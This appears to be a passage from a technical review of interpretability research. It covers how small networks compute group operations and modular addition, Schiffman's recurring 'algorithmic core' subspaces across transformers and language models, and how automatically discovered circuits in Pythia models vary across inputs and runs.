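The last result is the most striking, because changing a trained network's nonlinearity would normally make it perform worse. The coset account predicts the improvement, since one neuron with an absolute value can compute what takes two with ReLU. Stander and colleagues say the representation-based algorithm does not predict it.

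They also reinterpret the evidence from the outputs. The number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place equals the number that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, so the trace counts the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share. A network that counts shared cosets could therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, so the dispute is about the intermediate steps.

### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

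Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account describes single neurons correctly but leaves out how the neurons fit together. Their own account uses a set $\mathcal B$ of vectors that the matrices of a representation only exchange with one another. For the standard representation of $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Given inputs $x$ and $y$, the circuit gives candidate $z$ the score

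$$-\sum_{b,b'\in\mathcal B} b^{\top}\rho(z)b'\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^{\top}\rho(x)v - v^{\top}\rho(y)b'\big],$$

with one or more neurons for each pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$. In the example above, the vectors correspond to the five places, and their inner products with $v$ are the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The formula requires every pair to use the same $v$, a condition that the coset account does not include. As a result, the score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which expresses how the candidate differs from the correct answer. If the circuit is correct for one pair of inputs, it is correct for all 14,400.

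This also explains a pattern that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learn the standard representation of $S_5$ more often than its product with the sign representation, although both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the product, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively. How often networks learn each representation of $S_5$ follows the size of these sets rather than the size of the matrices.

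To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about each trained network, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Compute the margin by which the correct answer beats every other answer in the idealised network. One pair of inputs is enough.
3. For every pair of inputs, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
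4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

The guarantee holds whether or not the explanation is true. A false explanation normally leads to an idealised network far from the real one, so the guaranteed accuracy is low or zero. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time than it takes to test every input.

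On 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but 0% for most of the rest, so the average guarantee was 50.4%. In many of these failures, Wu and colleagues found that the network did not fit their account, either because $v$ varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors were missing. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

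All 100 networks have the properties that both earlier papers found in single neurons, so checking for those properties would not have revealed which networks remained unexplained. The interventions were not decisive either, because Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated them on a network that the coset account cannot fit.

However, a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because someone else might find a less wasteful way to turn the explanation into a proof. A high guarantee also does not show that the explanation is unique, since another idealised network might be just as close to the real one.

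### One scheme beneath clock and pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They derive it from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem with a composite modulus into smaller ones. For example, if a sum modulo 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5, it must be 11. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and 11 is the only number in both cosets.

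A prime modulus has no nontrivial factors, and so no nontrivial cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of neighbouring numbers on a reordered circle. At frequency 2 modulo 7, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A neuron that computes the cosine at this frequency is positive on 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours on this circle. In the proposed algorithm, each frequency picks out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adding the contributions from all the frequencies singles out the number these cosets share. The algorithm is the same however a network produces the cosine waves.

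They tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention and ordinary-attention designs, for both prime and composite moduli. Nearly all first-layer neurons closely followed the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings when they replaced neurons with the fitted waves. In deeper transformers, fitting neurons after the first layer also required waves in $a+b$. Modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that produce them.

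The paper also estimates how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses $m$ random frequencies with equal weight, the correct answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus and $\rho$ is now a probability. For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.4. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 raises the number only to eight. In the experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

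One clear exception is an MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns all of the roughly $n/2$ available frequencies. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) relates the two algorithms by comparing the shapes of their hidden layers. At a single frequency, the angles of $a$ and $b$ can vary independently, so the possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring. Each first-layer neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, and each wave has a phase, which determines where it peaks. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the layer depends only on the sum of the points on the circle that represent $a$ and $b$, and the torus collapses to the disc found in the pizza algorithm. If the phases differ, the layer can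 keep the whole torus. The paper proves that the disc is a linear projection of the torus and argues that networks tend to arrive at a common shape in their output scores. Researchers can therefore describe a network by the joint distribution of its phases, which they can measure from the weights, instead of choosing between two named algorithms.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the two-dimensional circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The circle keeps neighbouring numbers close together, whereas neural collapse, an established theory of classifiers, would predict $p-1$ dimensions with all classes equally far apart. However, many networks failed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings, which suggests that the regularity has exceptions, unless the test is faulty.

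### How much has to agree

Suppose first that two networks must use the same frequencies to count as having the same algorithm. Separately trained networks will then often count as different, but some of the differences are only in how the numbers are labelled. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 113 preserves sums, because $3a+3b = 3(a+b)$, and it turns a network with frequency 14 into one with frequency 42. Multiplication can turn any single frequency into any other, but it cannot turn every set of frequencies into every other set, because it preserves the ratios between them. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five of the 56 frequencies modulo 113, and they fall into 68,211 classes of sets that multiplication can turn into one another. Relabelling therefore removes only a small part of the variation between seeds.

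If the intermediate steps must agree, whether clocks and pizzas implement the same algorithm depends on which steps the algorithm specifies. Suppose its only intermediate variable is the angle of $a+b$ at each frequency. Clocks and pizzas both compute this angle, and if we replace it with the angle from another input, both should return that input's answer. If so, they implement the same algorithm under causal abstraction. If the algorithm also includes the products $\cos w_ka\cos w_kb$ and $\sin w_ka\sin w_kb$, only the clock implements it.

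McCracken and colleagues require networks to share only the general scheme. That scheme rules out memorised tables and predicts the form of the first-layer neurons, but it does not predict that, modulo 7, 3 + 6 will have much smaller scores than 1 + 1 in a pizza with one frequency, while the two sums will have equal scores in a clock. Predicting which sums will fail first when noise disturbs the network requires the more detailed description.

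The evidence for a single scheme is also weaker for other groups. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets, citing Stander and colleagues' results on permutations as support. Wu and colleagues got no accuracy guarantee for those networks from the coset account, and even their more complete account explained only about half of the networks.

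## Subspaces that recur in independently trained transformers

Researchers found the common scheme behind modular addition by reverse-engineering very small networks. Schiffman tries to find what trained networks share without guessing the algorithm first. He searches a layer for an algorithmic core, a low-dimensional activation subspace that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs across trained models. He applies this method to four tasks, using models that range from networks trained on a toy problem with four tokens to language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

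### Minimal realisations

The idea comes from control theory, where linear systems have an exact solution to this problem. Such a system has a hidden state $x$, an input $u$ and an output $y$:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state changes. Take a system with three state variables that all start at zero:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1+u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -2x_2+u, \qquad \dot x_3 = -3x_3, \qquad y = x_1+x_3.$$

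We can delete $x_2$ because the output doesn't depend on it, even though the input drives it. We can also delete $x_3$, which is included in the output, because no input can move $x_3$ away from zero. The remaining variable $x_1$ still gives the right output for every input. In any linear system, the Kalman decomposition identifies the states that the input can reach and that affect the output. Deleting all the others leaves the minimal realisation, the smallest system with the same behaviour.

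Two minimal realisations of the same behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates. An invertible matrix $V$ turns $(A, B, C)$ into $(VAV^{-1}, VB, CV^{-1})$, which changes the entries of $A$ but not its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues are invariants. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn, and a pair of complex eigenvalues describes a rotation, possibly with stretching.

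No such theorem exists for transformers. Schiffman borrows the principle and looks for directions that the input drives and the output depends on.

### Extracting a core

1. Choose a layer and a function $f$ that turns its activations into $K$ numbers measuring the task, such as the output scores. Run $N$ inputs, record the layer's $D$ activations for each, subtract the mean, and store the result in a table $H$ with one row per input.
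2. For each input, compute the Jacobian of $f$, the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each activation on each of the $K$ numbers. Stack these tables into $J$, which has $NK$ rows and $D$ columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $HJ^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Every entry of $HJ^{\top}$ is the inner product of one input's activations with one gradient, so large singular values come from directions in which the activations vary and to which the output responds.
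4. Map the first $r$ columns of $U$ back into activation space. The core is the span of $H^{\top}U_r$. If $Q$ is an orthonormal basis for it, $P = QQ^{\top}$ projects activations onto the core.
5. Test the core by ablation. Replacing the activations $h$ by $Ph$ keeps only the core, and replacing them by $h-Ph$ removes it.
6. Write the activations in core coordinates, $z = Q^{\top}h$, and fit a linear operator to them by least squares, for instance $z_{t+1}\approx Az_t$ for consecutive tokens. Then examine its eigenvalues.

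Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated neurons. The first varies most but doesn't affect the output, the second is constant although changing it would affect the output, and the third varies and affects the output. Principal component analysis (PCA) would pick the first neuron because it depends only on variance, while the core is the third. If the first neuron instead always has the same value as the third, the core lies along the diagonal between them, even though the first still doesn't affect the output. A core, unlike a minimal realisation, can therefore include activity that has no effect on the output.

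*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) had already combined activations with a singular value decomposition of Jacobians, but it used the Jacobians between neighbouring layers to find features that interact sparsely.

Schiffman chooses the size $r$ from the singular values alone for the Markov chain and subject-verb agreement. For modular addition and indirect object identification, the choice also depends on the ablations, so the subspace is partly selected to pass them. For these two tasks, the small number of dimensions the method needs is more informative than passing the ablations. At one checkpoint of the addition networks, keeping about 10 dimensions preserved accuracy, and removing about 18 brought it close to chance. Taking directions from the same space in random order required 44 and 49 dimensions for the same two results.

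### A Markov chain with four tokens

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds on a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The chain has four tokens arranged in a ring. Each token repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in the ring, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Schiffman found a three-dimensional core in each network's 64-dimensional hidden state. Accuracy was 74.8% for the whole network, 74.8% with only the core, and 24–26% without the core, which is about chance.

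The cores lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees. Yet for each pair of networks, canonical correlation analysis gives two correlations of 0.999 and a third between 0.93 and 0.96. The fitted operators also have nearly the same eigenvalues as the chain.

| | Complex pair | Real eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.50 |
| Network 1 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.51 |
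| Network 2 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.49 |
| Network 3 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.48 |

We should expect this near-orthogonality by chance. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or 0.047, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. The measured overlaps were about 0.03.

The task itself forces much of the agreement. To predict well, the hidden state has to distinguish the four possible current tokens. Suppose it holds nothing else, so that each token has a fixed vector, and the four vectors do not all lie in one plane. Then, whatever the vectors are:

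- After we subtract their mean, they span exactly three dimensions.
- An invertible linear map turns any such set of four centred vectors into any other, so all three canonical correlations are 1.
- The average next vector is a linear function of the current one. If the rows of $Z$ are the centred vectors and $T$ is the chain's table of transition probabilities, the fitted operator satisfies $ZA^{\top} = TZ$. It therefore has the same eigenvalues as $T$, apart from the eigenvalue 1 that every such table has.

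For example, we can assign the tokens the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) without training anything. The operator is then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.25&-0.25\\0.25&0.75&0\\0&0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5. The matching spectra are thus a property of the data that any good representation of the current token would reproduce.

Schiffman ran controls on 12 seeds. The third canonical correlation was 0.95 for cores from trained networks, 0.45 for cores from untrained networks and 0.16 for random subspaces, although the first correlation was about 0.9 even for these controls. Training therefore makes the current token dominate the hidden state. The controls do not establish that the networks all reached the same solution out of several possible ones, because these measures barely distinguish one good solution from another.

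### Rotations in modular addition

Modular addition can be solved in more ways. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53 on half of the 2,809 pairs. All three had grokked by epoch 800, and cores that passed both ablation tests appeared at about the same time.

Here the linear operator maps the average core activation for each answer $c$ to the average for $c+1$. Before grokking, its eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking they moved onto the circle, so the operator had become a set of rotations. The method recovered the circles of the Fourier algorithm without anyone specifying them. But the three networks used different frequencies, so their operators had different eigenvalues and shared only the property that "add 1" is a rotation.

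As training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed to stop the network from doing addition rose sharply. When Schiffman copied the networks at epoch 900 and trained the copies without weight decay, their cores stayed compact. This is good evidence that weight decay drives the growth, since the copies and the originals started from the same weights and kept the same dropout (random silencing of units during training).

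The number of rotations also approached its maximum of 26, but this adds little to the evidence. Once centred, the averages for the 53 answers can span at most 52 dimensions. If they span all 52, there is always a linear operator that shifts each average exactly to the next, and it has all 26 rotations, whatever the network has learned. The rotations at grokking are stronger evidence, because most sets of 53 averages in about 15 dimensions allow no such operator.

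### Why weight decay spreads the computation

It may seem odd that a penalty on large weights makes a core bigger. Schiffman explains this with a short minimisation argument. Let $\alpha_k$ be the strength with which a network uses frequency $k$, and let $\psi_k = 1-\cos(2\pi k/p)$ be that frequency's contribution to the correct answer's lead over a neighbouring wrong answer. If the frequencies use separate weights, training after grokking approximately solves

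$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the required lead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cheapest solution makes each $\alpha_k$ proportional to $\psi_k$, so every frequency is active. With two frequencies that each have $\psi = 1$ and a required lead of 1, using only one costs $1^2 = 1$, while using both at half strength costs $\tfrac14+\tfrac14 = \tfrac12$.

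The constraint covers only neighbouring wrong answers, but the conclusion still holds if we require the same lead over every wrong answer. When $p$ is prime, relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, so the optimal solution gives every frequency the same strength, $2\delta/p$.

The assumed penalty is a bigger problem. It is the square of the strength, which would be right if one set of weights determined that strength. In a transformer, the strength depends on a product of weights from several layers. This is also true of a network with one hidden layer that squares its neurons' inputs. Halving a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in that network reduces its output to an eighth, so it takes eight such neurons to match the original. Their sum of squared weights is $8\times\tfrac14 = 2$ times as large, so in this case weight decay favours using fewer neurons.

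*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for networks of this squaring type with at least $4(p-1)$ hidden neurons. Among all weight settings of a given size, those with the largest lead for the correct answer use every frequency, with only one per neuron. But size here is the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, so the eight half-size neurons have the same total size as the single neuron. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary weight decay either, and the two-branch experiment is better evidence for the spreading than either derivation.

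Other studies find that weight decay concentrates a computation, but they measure different quantities. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), weight decay brings each neuron closer to a single frequency. The core can still grow, because individual neurons can specialise while the network as a whole uses more frequencies.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs to add modulo 31 and measured how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer the networks used. They based this effective number on how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the neurons. With the optimiser Adam and weight decay added to the gradient, the effective number was about 154, and 84 neurons were nearly unused. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally large learning signal, the effective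 number rose to 254, but the networks still used the same Fourier algorithm.

Under the standard rule, the circuit shrank before grokking and changed little afterwards. Adam rescales the learning signal and the decay term together, and Sager and colleagues trace the concentration to neurons whose learning signal is small compared with the decay term. Schiffman used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient. In one AdamW setting, Sager and colleagues found the computation already widely spread. The size of a circuit or core therefore depends partly on the optimiser, so researchers comparing sizes between networks should keep the optimiser fixed.

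### Predicting the delay before grokking

Schiffman uses the same reasoning to predict how long a network takes to grok after it has memorised the training data. Let $m(t)$ be the correct answer's lead on unseen sums. He assumes that weight decay $\omega$ shrinks the lead, and that the training loss produces a correction whose strength is also proportional to $\omega$:

$$\dot m = -\omega m + c\,\omega\sum_k\psi_k^2, \qquad \sum_k\psi_k^2 = \tfrac34p.$$

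Starting from zero, the lead climbs towards a level proportional to $p$. The network groks when the lead reaches the threshold $\delta$, after a delay of

$$\tau = -\Omega\ln\!\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right)\approx\frac{\Omega\,p_{\text{crit}}}{p},$$

where $\Omega$ is inversely proportional to the weight decay and the approximation holds for large $p$. Each additional frequency contributes to the lead, so a larger modulus shortens the delay. Below $p_{\text{crit}}$ the lead never reaches the threshold.

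The formula fits well. For two-layer transformers with seven moduli from 31 to 101, the best-fitting constants were $\Omega\approx 3{,}800$ and $p_{\text{crit}}\approx 21$. With these constants, the formula predicts delays of about 4,300 steps for modulus 31 and 890 for modulus 101. Networks with moduli 11, 13 and 17 did not grok within 50,000 steps. The delay was nearly inversely proportional to weight decay.

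A larger modulus also provides more training pairs, which could explain the shorter delay. To check this, Schiffman enlarged the training set for modulus 31, either by training on several copies of the task with separate tokens or by giving every number two or three interchangeable names. The delay stayed within about 34% of the prediction for modulus 31, while a prediction based on dataset size was wrong by a factor of two to four. The main weakness is the derivation, which assumes the proportional correction and takes its two constants from the fit.

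### One axis for subject-verb agreement

The claims about language models expanded between versions of Schiffman's paper. The abstract of the first version, from February 2026, covers only GPT-2 models. The ICML 2026 abstract covers agreement in six language models, and the latest version adds indirect object identification. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a detailed critique yet.

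The agreement experiment uses 1,200 prompts like "The key to the cabinets", in which the second noun always differs in number from the subject. The measure $f$ is the sum of the model's scores for "are" and "were" minus the sum for "is" and "was". Schiffman extracted a core at every layer and kept the one whose reversal affected the verb most. In all six models, this core was a single axis in a late layer.

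The table gives the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural score than a singular prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the model always ranks the wrong verb higher.

| Model | Unchanged | Only the axis | Without the axis | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
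| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing the axis lowers the score well below chance, probably because the models then follow the second noun, which always has the wrong number.

Reversing the axis during text generation made GPT-2 Medium continue the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". At each step, the procedure measured the model's preference and set the intervention just strong enough to reverse it, so its success with the four verbs used in that measurement is unsurprising. More interestingly, the errors spread to "has" and "have", which the measurement did not include.

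Schiffman compared the models by correlating the prompts' positions on each model's axis. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Any two axes that separate singular from plural prompts will correlate, even if they share nothing else. The correlations remained positive after he removed the effect of both nouns' number, so the axes seem to share something more, but the raw correlations overstate how much.

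The hand-chosen measure also helps explain why the core has only one dimension. The measure is a single number, and little computation remains between the activations in a late layer and the output. In GPT-2 Large, the selected core lies after the last layer, where the measure is a linear function of the activations. Every prompt therefore has the same gradient, and the core can have at most one dimension. Schiffman replies that a single output number does not limit the core to one dimension at earlier points, because the gradient can vary between prompts. One layer earlier in GPT-2 Large, the second direction still had only about 1/2,500 of the energy of the first. His best evidence is indirect object identification, where an equally simple measure gives cores with many dimensions.

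Contrastive steering, a simpler method, also finds a direction close to the agreement axis. It subtracts the average activation for one kind of prompt from the average for another and uses the difference to control the model. Schiffman proves that the two methods give the same direction for a linear readout fitted by least squares. If $y$ holds the labels, 0 for singular and 1 for plural, the readout is $w = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}y$, and every gradient equals $w$. Step 4 of the extraction multiplies $w$ by $H^{\top}H$, which cancels the inverse and leaves $H^{\top}y$, which is proportional to the difference between the two averages. In the six language models, the absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.92, so for agreement, the comparison across models is more novel than the axis.

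### Two sites for indirect object identification

For the sentences about Mary and John, $f$ is the score of one name minus the score of the other. Schiffman first looked for a core only at the last token and found one in each model, with between 7 and 21 dimensions. Keeping only this core preserved the right answer, and reversing it almost always produced the wrong name. But removing it left the answer mostly intact, so the core was sufficient but not necessary.

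These results are compatible because the test scores depend on which name the model ranks higher, not by how much. Suppose the correct name leads by 4 points, 3 from the core and 1 from elsewhere. Without the core it still leads by 1, but reversing the core makes it trail by 2. A core can therefore supply most of the lead and still count as unnecessary. Reversing a core may also activate a normally dormant pathway, as in the dispute over subspace illusions, so the removal test matters.

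He then extracted cores at two sites, the repeated name and the last token, from pairs of sentences that differ only in which name occurs twice. The smallest pair of cores that passed all the tests had 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Only 6 to 51 dimensions were enough to preserve and reverse the answer, so most of the total serves to make the core necessary.

| Model | Dimensions, last token only | Score without this core | Dimensions, two sites | Score without both cores |
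|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 0.95 | 16 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 | 0.80 | 49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 17 | 0.99 | 62 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 15 | 1.00 | 67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 15 | 1.00 | 143 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 1.00 | 108 | 0.68 |

The last column gives scores for new names and sentence frames. Chance is 0.5, so the three largest models could still pick the right name more often than chance without their cores. On the sentences used for extraction, keeping the same number of principal components preserved the answer nearly as well as keeping the cores, with scores of at least 0.97, so testing sufficiency alone would hardly have distinguished the cores from ordinary high-variance directions. Removal distinguished them more clearly. Removing the cores lowered the score to 0.53–0.55, while removing the principal components left it at 0.64–1.00.

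To describe how the sites interact, Schiffman used normal runs to fit a linear operator that predicts the core state at the last token from the core state at the repeated name. He then used the operator to predict the effect of an interchange intervention that replaced the core state at the repeated name with the one from the paired sentence. The operator explained 61–87% of the resulting change at the last token, with an average of 77%.

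An operator from one model also worked in another after he fitted linear maps between the two models' cores on half of the shared sentence pairs. On the other half, transferred operators explained 60% of the change on average, compared with about 0% when he shuffled the sentences used to fit the maps. GPT-2 Small, whose core at the last token has only two dimensions, raises this average. Operators from other models explained 89% of the change in GPT-2 Small, compared with 50–63% in the other five models.

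The transfer is the paper's strongest evidence for structure shared between model families, because it predicts the effect of an intervention in a model without using that model's own operator. The transferred operators also capture more than a single direction for the answer. They removed 49% of the error left by the best fixed direction, compared with 69% for the models' own operators.

The fitted maps may explain part of this success, much as the task did in the Markov experiment. If both models represent the same facts about the names at both sites, linear maps can translate those facts between the models, and the target's own activations show how the two sites vary together. The transfer would then work even if the two models used different steps to compute the result in the attention heads and MLPs between the sites.

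## How circuits change with inputs, extraction runs, training and scale

Schiffman's cores are subspaces, but most research on language models looks for circuits made of attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them. These circuits often change when researchers use different prompts, repeat the search, or move to another checkpoint or model. The model may be computing its answer differently, or the search may have found a different subgraph that performs the same function. To tell which, researchers have to compare the circuits' parts and also test what the circuits do.

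### How automated searches choose edges

An automated search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge between two nodes means the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The search needs pairs of inputs, each made up of a normal input and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task depends on.

ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) tests edges one at a time. It replaces the activation passing along an edge with the one from the corrupted input, and permanently deletes the edge if this barely changes the KL divergence from the full model's output. Testing every edge is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient of the output measure. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted inputs.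 With both EAP and EAP-IG, the researcher then keeps the edges with the highest scores.

When two edges carry the same information and either one is enough, like the two copies of one bit in the earlier example, ACDC can delete whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit contains only one of them, although the model uses both. Small differences in the data can also determine whether ACDC keeps an edge whose effect is close to the threshold.

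### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task fixed and changes only how common the words are. Each input has five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again. The model should then predict the target. The corrupted version replaces the repeated words with random ones.

The researchers counted how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text and formed four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for length. A fifth condition, the control, mixes the bands and draws common words more often. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models predicted the target at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70M did so only 30–67% of the time, so its results deserve less weight.

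The table gives the average overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, and the accuracy of each circuit when corrupted activations replace everything outside it.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
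| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands. The difference is statistically reliable in every model, but most of the variation comes from repeating the extraction. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits of equal size would share about 56% of their edges if they came from the same band and 54% if they came from different bands. Their accuracy hardly depends on which band they came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between edges and accuracy "phantom specialisation".

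They also tested the edges that vary between bands by adding the edges specific to one band to the universal core (the edges selected in all five conditions). This improved accuracy on other bands 81% as much as on that band in Pythia-70M, and 97% as much in Pythia-1.4B.

The test behind these percentages seems to make the same comparison as the last two columns of the table. In every model, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole difference in accuracy between the universal core and the full circuit, which suggests that the test added all of the circuit's remaining edges, including those it shares with some other bands. The percentages rise with model size mainly because the universal core gets weaker, which increases the gain from 12 to 76 points while the own-band advantage stays between 1.6 and 2.9 points.

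The edges found in all five conditions (the universal core) alone reach 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Keeping every edge found in at least three conditions recovers at least 99% in all models above 70M. Redundancy would explain this difference. If two routes can do the same step and each search keeps one of them, then one route must appear in at least three of the five circuits, but neither is in the universal core unless all five searches keep the same one.

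### Differences that remain between frequency bands

Some results fit less well with the claim that the circuits are interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits are larger and contain many of the common-word circuits' edges, which could explain this asymmetry without a separate mechanism. Still, a researcher who needs a circuit that covers rare words could not use a common-word circuit.

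The own-band advantage is small but statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their edge-ablation method, because it disappears when they replace activations with zero. That argument is weak, since replacing activations with zero lowers the circuits' accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, leaving little to compare. The circuits work better when activations are replaced with their average. The advantage is not significant with that method either, but in the three largest models it is about 5 to 7 points, which is larger than with the original method.

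An interchange intervention gave more support for a shared computation. Replacing the residual stream at the last position with the one from another input made the four larger models predict the other input's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two inputs came from the same band. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. It therefore shows that the bands represent answers in the same way, but not that they compute them in the same way.

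Predictions also settle later in the model for rare words than for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied the output weights to intermediate layers and found that predictions settled 78–90% of the way through the model for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common words, but they do not know why.

The transfer test cannot rule out very small specialisation. It had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. ACDC makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so two bands that use the same edge at different positions would look alike. Bands that differ only in the features inside a component would also look alike.

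### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A circuit's measured performance depends on how much of the model the test leaves intact. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and corrupts the other 99, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100 because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

The universal core of Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. This gap of 85 percentage points was the largest, and the smallest was 22 points, in Pythia-70M. Both gaps were measured on the universal core, so we can't infer from them how much source-level evaluation would overstate the accuracy of a full circuit.

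According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components. Such an evaluation can show that two tasks use the same heads, but not that the selected connections between those heads are enough to perform either task.

### A task with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no difference between mechanisms may just be insensitive. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue token requires the model to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. The other requires it to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differ only in the cue therefore have different answers.

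Seven models learned both rules. In six, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised rule, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers ran the full procedure only on these six, whose two mechanisms they had already separated by a different method.

| Comparison | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the same rule | 0.79 | 99.9% |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | 57.7% |

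Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.14 by chance. The scoring compares only the answers under the two rules, so guessing would give about 50%. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms that rely on different components, but this is weak evidence about whether it would detect two that share most of their components, as the copying circuit and a specialised version of it probably would.

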